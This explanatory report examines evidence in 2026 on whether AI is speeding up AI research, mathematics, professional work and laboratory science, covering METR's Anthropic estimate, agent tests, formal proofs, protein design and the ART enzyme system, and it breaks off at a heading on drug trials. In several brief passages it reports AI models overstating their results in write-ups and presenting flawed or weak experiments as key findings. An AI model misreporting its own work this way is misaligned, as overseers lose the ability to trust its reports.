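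In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) suggested that METR's chart may instead show progress jumping once, when Anthropic moved to its Mythos models, and then continuing about 1.6 times as fast as before. A single jump could come from one good model, but the argument for an intelligence explosion depends on a lasting increase in speed, which dprkay's reading also includes. thezvi thinks the public models alone could fit a single jump with no other acceleration, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

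METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This partly answers the sceptics' objection that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models were improving. METR's conclusion doesn't cover the compute researchers use for experiments, which could also help them find better methods sooner.

If training compute grew at its usual rate, improvements in methods have to explain all the extra speed. Using the 42% and 58% shares again, and assuming that benchmark scores reflect both in those proportions, methods would have to improve this much faster:

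| Overall progress | Improvement in methods |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast (METR's lower figure) | 1.7 times as fast |
| 1.4 times (including all developers) | 2 times |
| 2 times (METR's main estimate) | 3.4 times |
| 3 times (METR's higher figure) | 5.8 times |

The shares are for the whole industry and may not fit Anthropic well. Still, doubling overall progress would be a much bigger achievement than it sounds, because nearly all of the increase would have to come from the part that research can affect. It would also mean that AI was helping with more of the work than the earlier example assumed, where coding went eight times as fast and progress only 1.2 times.

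METR lists several reasons why its estimate could be wrong. Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly before October 2025, and AECI favours tasks that are easy to check. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful models had become. METR saw no sign that shortages of data, compute or new ideas would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

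Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted details of bottlenecks and figures on improvements in methods. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that the details could give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. Before METR had reached a conclusion, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and making models more capable.

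METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used the company's models for free. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR was willing to contradict the company. Anthropic's public risk report in August had said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that more than two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

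KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR concluded the public report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

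The staff who did the work had not expected much acceleration, thezvi notes. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's conclusion is more convincing because its staff changed their minds after seeing the data, but so much of the evidence is hidden that the public still has to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

### Tests of AI working alone

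Outside tests of whether AI can do research without people have been much less encouraging. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models had thousands of dollars for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

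Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the problem. Their training data already included the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it. Any test of this kind soon becomes outdated, because a published discovery can end up in the next model's training data.

The task is important because AI would have to find better training methods to drive its own progress. It also had a measurable goal, which usually suits AI. The result is evidence against Dwarkesh Patel's view that AI could drive progress by persistently trying likely improvements, at least for the models Epoch tested. But it is based on a single discovery, and AI may only need to find many smaller improvements that people have missed.

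Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent on open-ended research. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credits for graphics chips and full web access. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference, and the original paper's authors then graded it.

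The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents' early ideas closely resembled the ones the human researchers had pursued. The agents then tested those ideas on small data sets, some artificial, and presented weak negative results as important findings.

The agents' mistakes look more like poor research judgement than a lack of technical skill. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. When AI reviewers criticised their papers, they added caveats instead of rethinking the experiments. They went through dozens of rounds of revision without getting an acceptance. They finished with hours left and less than half of the $3,000 spent, so more time or money would probably not have helped them much.

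Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew they were grading an AI's work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team also includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had already argued that AI's effects will be gradual. The team has published the agents' work on one of the papers so that others can judge it. The models are no longer the latest, and the team plans to test newer ones.

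These failures are compatible with METR's estimate of a doubling. At Anthropic, people chose the projects, noticed when an approach had failed and decided what to do next, while AI did a growing share of the work in between. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without that human direction, and the agents did badly. The weak-supervision experiment went well without people directing it day to day because the agents got a score for each idea they tried. So AI can speed up AI research a lot while people direct it, but may still be some way from doing the research without them.

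### The measurement that would help most

METR would like to see a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI, according to The Decoder. That would be much better than a survey, but researchers who refuse to work without AI would spoil it, just as developers who refused spoiled METR's follow-up study. It would also measure only how much AI helps each person, not how much faster a company's models improve.

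The most direct measurement for this dispute is how quickly training methods improve when compute stays the same. A company can train one model with last year's methods and another with this year's, then compare how much compute each needs to reach the same score. If this year's methods need a third as much, they are three times as efficient. Repeating this test every few months would show whether methods were improving faster, and comparing the results with the growth in research staff and experiments would help show how much of the speedup came from AI.

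People who expect superintelligence soon and people who doubt it can both explain a single doubling in the pace of AI software improvement. In the economic model by Cunningham and colleagues, AI makes software improve a little more than twice as fast, but no intelligence explosion follows. That speedup is roughly what the lower end of METR's range would require, while METR's main estimate would require considerably more. If each new model made methods improve faster still, even after allowing for extra staff and compute, that would be strong evidence that AI progress was speeding itself up. If the rate rose once and then levelled off, the case for superintelligence within a few years would be much weaker. Anthropic showed METR data on how fast its methods are improving but redacted the estimates from the public report.

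## Whether success in mathematics carries over to open-ended work

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed covers only well-specified tasks that are easy to grade. AI has advanced fastest on tasks like these, and furthest in mathematics. Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to make similar progress in AI research, and soon after in other fields. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended tasks, and doubt that success on checkable tasks leads to success on open-ended ones.

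"Open-ended" can mean that there is no quick, reliable test of the result, or that nobody has specified the task. Designing a logo for a client is open-ended in the first sense, because the client has specified the task but a person has to judge the result. Deciding what a laboratory should study next is open-ended in both senses. Most of the evidence from outside mathematics concerns tasks that, like the logo, are specified but have no quick, reliable test.

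### What AI proved in 2026

The Riemann hypothesis is about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ...

Riemann extended the function to complex numbers and conjectured that it equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes below x is always close to a standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

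Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20 after about six weeks' work with Claude, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, which uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge came up with a series of transformations to replace that technique, and Claude calculated how many were needed, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says he is not yet an expert in them. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, as thezvi reports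 in *AI #196*.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In September OpenAI proved that when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid, the equations can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. The official statement of the Millennium Prize problem allows such a force. About 10,000 agents found the proof, but how much they relied on human work is disputed. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method to solve a related one, but OpenAI denies this. Buckmaster also says that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck calls this claim "false and inflammatory".

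The theorem is true whoever is right about where the method came from. The agents showed that they could carry out a plan, and if the method didn't come from Buckmaster and Alpöge, they also showed that they could find one. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with a lot of help from AI, that the equations blow up even with no outside force. Terence Tao described it on his blog that month.

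Linear operators generalise matrices to spaces with infinitely many dimensions. Every square complex matrix larger than 1 by 1 only scales the vectors along some line, so it maps that line into itself. The invariant subspace problem, open for decades, was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space also maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. In December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with an operator that has no such subspace. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and a formal version passed computer checks.

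OpenAI also settled how fast a computer can multiply two large matrices. The textbook method takes about n³ operations for n-by-n matrices, and decades of research had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the best possible exponent to be 2. In October, OpenAI's AI found a faster method, and outside researchers have re-proved that result. In November, the AI proved that the best exponent is exactly 9/4 (Andreas Maier, November 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). If n is 10,000, n³ is a trillion and n^(9/4) is a billion. Real computers may gain much less, because these counts leave out constant factors, which are often huge in methods of this kind.

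Test scores rose just as fast, and faster than most forecasters expected. In July 2025, Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems whose answers software can check. The best model at the time scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%. The test is now so easy that it can't distinguish between the best models.

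### Why mathematics suits AI

In mathematics, AI can afford to fail most of the time. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University made this point in July 2026 in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026). If AI tries 1,000 problems and solves 1% of them, he said, that is ten good papers a year, which would be a fantastic career for a mathematician. Repeated attempts at one problem help in the same way. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

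1 − (1−p)^N

With p at 1%, 300 attempts give a 95% chance.

This works only if something can pick out the successful attempts. Suppose a reviewer accepts every good answer but also 5% of the bad ones. Of those 300 attempts, the reviewer would accept about three good answers and fifteen bad ones, so only one in six accepted answers would be right. Lean would reject all the bad ones. The difference also affects training, because rewarding bad answers that the reviewer accepted trains the model to fool reviewers.

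Even with Lean, people must check that the statement at the top of the file is the famous problem, because Lean confirms only that the argument proves that statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People had already written that version, but nobody has an equally exact statement of what would count as a good business strategy.

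AI can also make more work checkable. Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took people months to verify in the 1990s. In 2024, mathematicians began translating it into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and expected the project to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude produced a complete computer-checked proof in 11 days, working largely on its own. So some open-ended tasks could become checkable, probably most easily those where people already agree on what would make an answer correct.

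### Tests on ordinary professional work

Epoch AI tests models on work that its own staff do. When one of its researchers first tried this in February 2026, AI failed every task. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by hand, using the standards they apply to human work. Scores show the percentage of requirements a model met, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

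*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reported that none of the six models Epoch tested met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. If the two rounds of tests are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in little more than a month, while OpenAI's didn't change.

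An automatic test would miss many of the mistakes. In one pilot experiment in October, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented this as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but produced a graph too cluttered to read easily. In November's research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which could slow further progress because a model that can't recognise better work is a poor grader for training the next one.

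"None met the standard" sounds worse than it is, partly because Epoch drops tasks that AI has mastered. It removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and now partly automates that work. A task also fails if the model misses a single requirement. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has the same, independent chance of meeting each:

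| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real requirements aren't independent, and models probably meet the easy ones first. But the table shows how a steady rise in quality could leave people checking everything for a long time and then quite suddenly make much of the checking unnecessary.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects well enough for a reasonable client to accept the work. The projects come from fields such as product design, game development and data analysis. The journalist Rachyl Jones reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (2025) that a panel of 40 judges accepted only 2.5% of the projects by the best agent, Manus. In November 2026, Anthropic's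 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

AI is therefore still much worse at freelance work than at mathematics, but it is improving very fast at both. Percentage points are a poor measure of whether the gap is growing, because a score near 100% can barely rise. Odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) give a fairer comparison. The odds of success rose about 27-fold on the Remote Labor Index in a little over a year, and about 770-fold on FrontierMath Tier 4 in 14 months. By this measure, AI improved faster at mathematics, so Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the gap grew, but "chasm" seems too strong a word when AI is now catching up with professionals at freelance work.

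Another 27-fold rise in the odds would take the freelance score to about 95% by late 2027. This projection is very fragile because it depends on one model. The next two models scored 21%, which is only about a tenfold rise in the odds, and another such rise would give 73%. Either score would be hard to reconcile with the view that AI succeeds only where software can check the result.

But the index can't show whether skill at checkable tasks carried over, because AI companies also pay experts to write and grade professional tasks and may have trained their models directly on work like this. If mathematical skill transferred reliably, GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of FrontierMath, should have done better than 21%. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's overall index of benchmarks but were 17 points apart on tasks from Epoch's staff. Ordinary work evidently depends a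 lot on something benchmarks don't measure, and Anthropic seems to have given its models more of it.

One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* illustrates the mixed results. It defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and rates Fable 5.2 "almost" there. Given one instruction and no public documentation, Fable 5.2 turned a small keyboard into a games console and wrote six games for it. Yet the model falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. These gaps are harder to describe now that they no longer come from simple errors or made-up facts.

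### Whether AI research is checkable enough

Patel's forecast depends on AI research being enough like mathematics for AI to speed it up greatly. Much of that research has a measurable goal. For example, researchers can compare two training methods using the same amount of compute.

Unlike a proof, though, the comparison is noisy. Two training runs with the same method can give different scores because of chance, such as the order of the data. Let σ be the typical variation between runs and Δ the true improvement. If a researcher wants the improvement to be at least twice the uncertainty in the comparison, each method needs about

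n = 8 × (σ/Δ)²

runs. An improvement half the size of the noise takes 32 runs of each method, and one a tenth of the size takes 800. Checking also becomes less reliable as AI tests more ideas. Of 1,000 worthless ideas, about 23 would pass this test by luck, and researchers would have to run further experiments to weed them out.

Lean rejects a proof with a false step, but software that trains and scores models will run a badly designed comparison and still produce a number. When GPT-6 Astra mistook the effect of its own short answer limit for a discovery, the calculations were correct, but the experiment didn't measure what it was supposed to. The lack of an automatic check on experimental design may be one reason agents did so poorly in the outside tests of AI research, even when they could do all the engineering.

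AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* accepts that AI could speed up narrow work such as making training more efficient. It doubts that this would lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress, though it calls its findings tentative. But training efficiency isn't very narrow. If a better training method halves the compute needed to reach a given prediction error, a company can use the saved compute to make the model better at everything it learns, including work that is hard to grade. However, a better training method can't give the company a good decision about which abilities to train for or how to grade them.

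Checkable research is probably enough for a large acceleration, and METR's findings at Anthropic are consistent with that. Whether it would be enough to reach superintelligence is less clear, because a long series of efficiency gains could still leave a model unable to choose well which experiment to run next.

### Solving problems and finding new concepts

Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics videos 3Blue1Brown, spoke to Patel in 2026, before AI had solved any Millennium Prize problem. He described two ways AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis. One was to connect fields that people already understand. The number theorist Hugh Montgomery, for example, showed the physicist Freeman Dyson a formula about the zeta function's zeros, and Dyson recognised it from the study of energy levels in atomic nuclei. A model that knows both fields should be able to spot such a link without a chance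 conversation.

Or the proof might require what Sanderson called building a new mountain. To prove Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians had to develop one large body of ideas about elliptic curves and another about modular forms before they could even ask the question that connected them. Sanderson thought that coming up with such ideas took a different skill from any AI had at the time.

The November proof seems to rely more on connecting existing ideas than on developing deep new ones. Alpöge adapted Stepanov's method from a neighbouring field, and he, not Claude, found the replacement for the missing technique. This judgement may change, because nobody yet fully understands the proof. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" by it but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

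There is also some evidence that AI can produce original ideas. In August Claude made progress on a different question about the zeta function, and Maynard said that the problem had needed a "new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* reported this but stressed that neither people nor AI had made any progress on the Riemann hypothesis. The proof of the hypothesis came about three months later. It is therefore risky to treat what AI can't do in a given month as a lasting limit, although finding a new idea to solve a known problem is still a smaller achievement than creating a new field.

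Tao doubts that developers can train AI to find important concepts the way they train it to solve problems. In Patel's interview *Terence Tao*, from earlier in 2026, he said that AI has made producing ideas almost effortless, so the hard part is now testing them and telling which ones advance a subject. Scientists can usually agree about one paper within a few years, but not about a thousand new papers a day.

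His example comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler had data on six planets when he found that

T² = a³

where T is how many years a planet takes to go around the Sun and a is its distance from the Sun, compared with the Earth's. Johann Bode later promoted a rule that fitted the planets' distances to a doubling sequence:

a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^n

Bode's rule then passed two tests that look very convincing. It predicted a planet at 19.6 astronomical units from the Sun, and astronomers found Uranus at 19.2. It predicted another at 2.8, where they found Ceres. But it predicted the next planet at 38.8, and Neptune is at 30.1. A grader with only the early data would have rewarded both Kepler's rule, which is a law of nature, and Bode's, which was a coincidence. Scientists needed Isaac Newton's theory of gravity to explain why Kepler's was true.

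Tao's wider point is that the value of a concept depends on what people later do with it, so he said judging concepts "may never be something that you can just reinforcement learn". This is a good objection to training models on how useful a concept turns out to be, which might not be known for a century. It is a weaker objection to other ways of learning judgement. Mathematicians learn which ideas are promising much sooner than that, from teachers, old papers and their own failures, and models can at least read the papers.

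The three mathematicians in Quanta Magazine's July discussion valued proofs less than outsiders might expect. Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study questioned whether proof is the central activity of mathematics and compared his own work to telling a story. Kontorovich said solving problems is one small part of the job, which also includes finding definitions, structures and new questions. If they are right, the results of 2026 overstate how much of mathematics AI can do, let alone how much of science.

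Kontorovich also gave an example of AI helping with the rest. Paul Erdős had conjectured a limit on how many pairs of points, among n points on a flat surface, can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model found an arrangement that exceeded the limit. About a week later, people used ideas from that solution to disprove the sum-product conjecture, which had seemed completely unrelated. They had recognised a new technique in the model's answer, though the model had not been trying to develop one. Mathematics could advance quickly this way even if AI never learns to judge which ideas matter, but only as fast as people can read what it produces.

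## Whether laboratory science and the economy are speeding up

Outside mathematics and AI research, AI is saving scientists time on desk work, but nobody has yet measured a comparable rise in discoveries, new medicines or productivity. This is limited evidence against the forecasts, because a new drug or a reorganised industry can take ten years or more to follow from an idea. Any early effect should appear in the work scientists do before an experiment starts.

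### What scientists report

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day. On average they thought it saved them just under seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. For someone who works 45 hours a week, that means doing what used to take about 52 hours, a gain of about 16%.

Mihai Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the scientists did not account for this when they estimated their savings, they probably save closer to five or six hours.

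About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection. Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month, one in ten of which is right, and has time to test eight. It makes 0.8 discoveries a month on average. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses without improving them, the laboratory still makes 0.8 discoveries, and its backlog grows by twelve a month instead of two. But if AI could also rule out half the wrong hypotheses before anyone tested them, the same eight tests would yield about 1.5 discoveries.

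So if AI were good at discarding bad ideas, it could nearly double the rate of discovery without speeding up any experiments. The growing backlogs suggest that AI is still better at producing bad ideas than at discarding them, though a cut in a laboratory's budget would also lengthen its backlog. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that scientific agents raise for policymakers and funders. Automated laboratories can't yet do much of this validation. James Zou of Stanford University told Hall that they mostly handle some chemistry experiments, that work with animals is much harder to automate, and that the laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

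Surveys can't establish how much faster science is going. People misjudge how much time AI saves them, as the software developers in METR's 2025 trial did. This survey had no comparison group of similar scientists working without AI, and its participants came from online panels, which may have attracted heavy users. Saving time also doesn't necessarily speed up science, because a scientist could use the extra hour for an important experiment or for a paper that nobody needs. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists reported a shift towards safer questions.

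Records of what scientists ask AI to do avoid some of these problems. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Scientists often asked AI to propose what to investigate when they were looking for a new direction, but usually supplied the question themselves when they were developing a specific one. They came back to clarify, check or revise the output after about a third of requests, and more often when the request needed more expertise.

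In an accompanying survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. All of them had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so this result is unsurprising.

### More papers, and a study that MIT disowned

Publication records cover far more scientists than any survey. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI, and checked the model's accuracy against experts' judgements. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations, or about 1.6 times as many per paper. They also became team leaders 1.37 years earlier.

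To measure the effect on whole fields, the researchers placed papers on a kind of map where similar topics lie close together. Papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers, and the scientists who built on them engaged with one another's work 22% less. A likely reason is that AI is most useful where data are already plentiful, which draws people towards the same well-studied questions. Hao and colleagues note that such crowding can also help, because more people repeat and extend one another's results.

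The gains for individuals probably overstate what AI did for them. Ambitious scientists with large teams may take up new tools first, and they would have published more anyway. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause, and that their method misses AI use that a paper doesn't mention. It would miss many scientists who only use a chatbot to read and write, as the ChatGPT users mostly did. Much of the AI in these papers is also older machine learning, such as programs that classify images, rather than the agents of 2026.

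*Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) used preprints, papers that scientists post before peer review, to study the newer tools. It found that scientists who adopted language models wrote more papers and drew on a more diverse earlier literature, which is hard to reconcile with a simple story of AI narrowing science. It also found that polished writing was no longer a reliable sign of good work. Neither study counts discoveries, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have shown how far the number of papers can rise without a matching rise in progress.

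In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that it had no confidence in the data or results of a paper that had seemed, for a few months, to measure inventions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), Aidan Toner-Rodgers, who had been a doctoral student at MIT, described what happened when a large company gave an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists. The paper had looked careful. It reported a survey with 447 replies and compared the 44% response rate with the usual rate in top economics journals. Well-known economists, including Daron Acemoglu, had praised it.

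Its findings are therefore no evidence either way. Readers couldn't check the data, which supposedly came from a company that the paper didn't name. That is a reason for some caution about other work in this area, much of which relies on private records that outsiders can't inspect, including the messages that Google and OpenAI hold.

### Proteins that a general model designed

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Designing one means finding a useful shape and a sequence of amino acids that will fold into it. Biologists already had specialised AI models for this, but OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* explains that these models take expertise to use and can't easily accept new kinds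 of instruction. Users can switch a general model to a different task by changing the prompt.

In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and wrote code to generate shapes for minibinders, small proteins that attach to a target. A specialised model then proposed the sequences, and other models helped choose which candidates to make. OpenAI's partner Onava tested the chosen candidates in the laboratory. The table combines this experiment with several others, using figures from Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026).

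| What GPT-6 models had to design | Proteins tested | Proteins that bound |
|---|---|---|
| New minibinders for five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| New sequences for known minibinders of MDM2 | 88 | 75 (85%) |
| New sequences for known minibinders of VEGF-A | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| New sequences for known minibinders of PD-1 | 59 | 8 (14%) |
| Sequences for three entirely new shapes | 107 | 14 (13%) |
| New binding loops for six small antibodies | 182 | 128 (70%) |
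| Altered fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The models mostly did much better when they started from a protein that already worked. They may have learned general rules of protein design and find small changes easier. They may also be partly relying on memorized training data, which some scientists suspect, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. OpenAI's best evidence against pure memorization is that, for one new shape, a model proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding.

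An 11% success rate is useful because a laboratory needs only one good binder. If every candidate independently had that chance, testing 26 would give a 95% chance of at least one success. But the rate varied a lot between targets. IL-17A, a protein involved in inflammation, accounted for 18 of the 35 successes, and TrkA for only one. If Onava tested equal numbers for each target, the success rate for TrkA was about 1.6%, and a laboratory would need to test around 190 candidates for the same chance of a success.

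This is better evidence that general models are catching up with specialised ones than that biology is speeding up. Infobae reports that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised model, found higher success rates, though teams differ in how strictly they choose candidates and what they count as binding. In one set of computer tests, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. The general models are still clearly worse at predicting a protein's complete structure. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI* that Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist at the University of Zurich, expects specialised models to stay ahead on most individual tasks.

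Binding is also an early step, because a protein can attach to its target without changing what the target does. Kasanmascheff notes that researchers would still have to find out how selectively the new proteins bind, how stable they are and what effect they have in living things. Animal tests and human trials would follow. Approved antibodies already block VEGF-A, IL-17A and PD-L1, three of the five targets, so a new drug for any of those three would also have to improve on an existing medicine.

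### The CRISPR-like system

Anthropic's result from September 2026 is a discovery at an earlier stage, a biological system that nobody yet knows how to use. Its scientists gave Claude a high-level instruction to search DNA databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA. According to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026), about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, picked out about 3,500 candidates and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. Bacteria's CRISPR systems contain a similar row.

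Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. The company wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) that Claude had found it "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Biologists already knew of the enzyme, but Claude recognised the repeats and a partner gene next to it. Experiments then indicated that the virus copies the repeats into separate short RNAs, as bacteria do with CRISPR repeats.

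Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, soon said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), first published in *The New York Times*, reports that he came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. His team had recognised the significance of the repeats more than a year before Anthropic did, but had not published. However, he had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about them. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that many people in the field knew of the systems.

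Mestre told CNN that Claude might have learned of the work in training, but he thought it more plausible that people had guided the search more than the term "autonomous discovery" suggests, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of taking the work deliberately. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists have no access to those transcripts.

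*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the Anthropic team's paper by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, offers some evidence that Claude noticed the pattern itself. Records of its sessions show it examining the raw DNA and recognising the unusual repeats, and the team traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. That makes simple recall less likely. But a team of experts may still have steered the agents towards a promising area, which is Mestre's other explanation, and Anthropic had not described its exact prompts when it announced the result.

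What the agents did in 21 hours matters more for the speed of science than Mestre's claim to have been first. Anthropic says an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for the same analysis. Comparing the 21 hours with Mestre's four years would be unfair because his team went on to study the systems in detail. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that AI excels at searching for a needle in a haystack and can quickly follow many unproductive paths, which is useful in a field with billions of unexamined gene sequences.

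Researchers still have to do the slow part, which is finding out what ART does for the virus, whether people can reprogram it to act on a chosen piece of DNA, and whether it works safely in human cells. It took about 25 years to turn CRISPR's repeats into a gene-editing tool, and another 11 for the first medicine based on that tool to win approval, in 2023. AI might shorten the first delay by suggesting uses sooner, but Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that robots aren't close to doing the fiddly, one-off experiments that a good student does almost by instinct.

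### AI-designed drugs in trials

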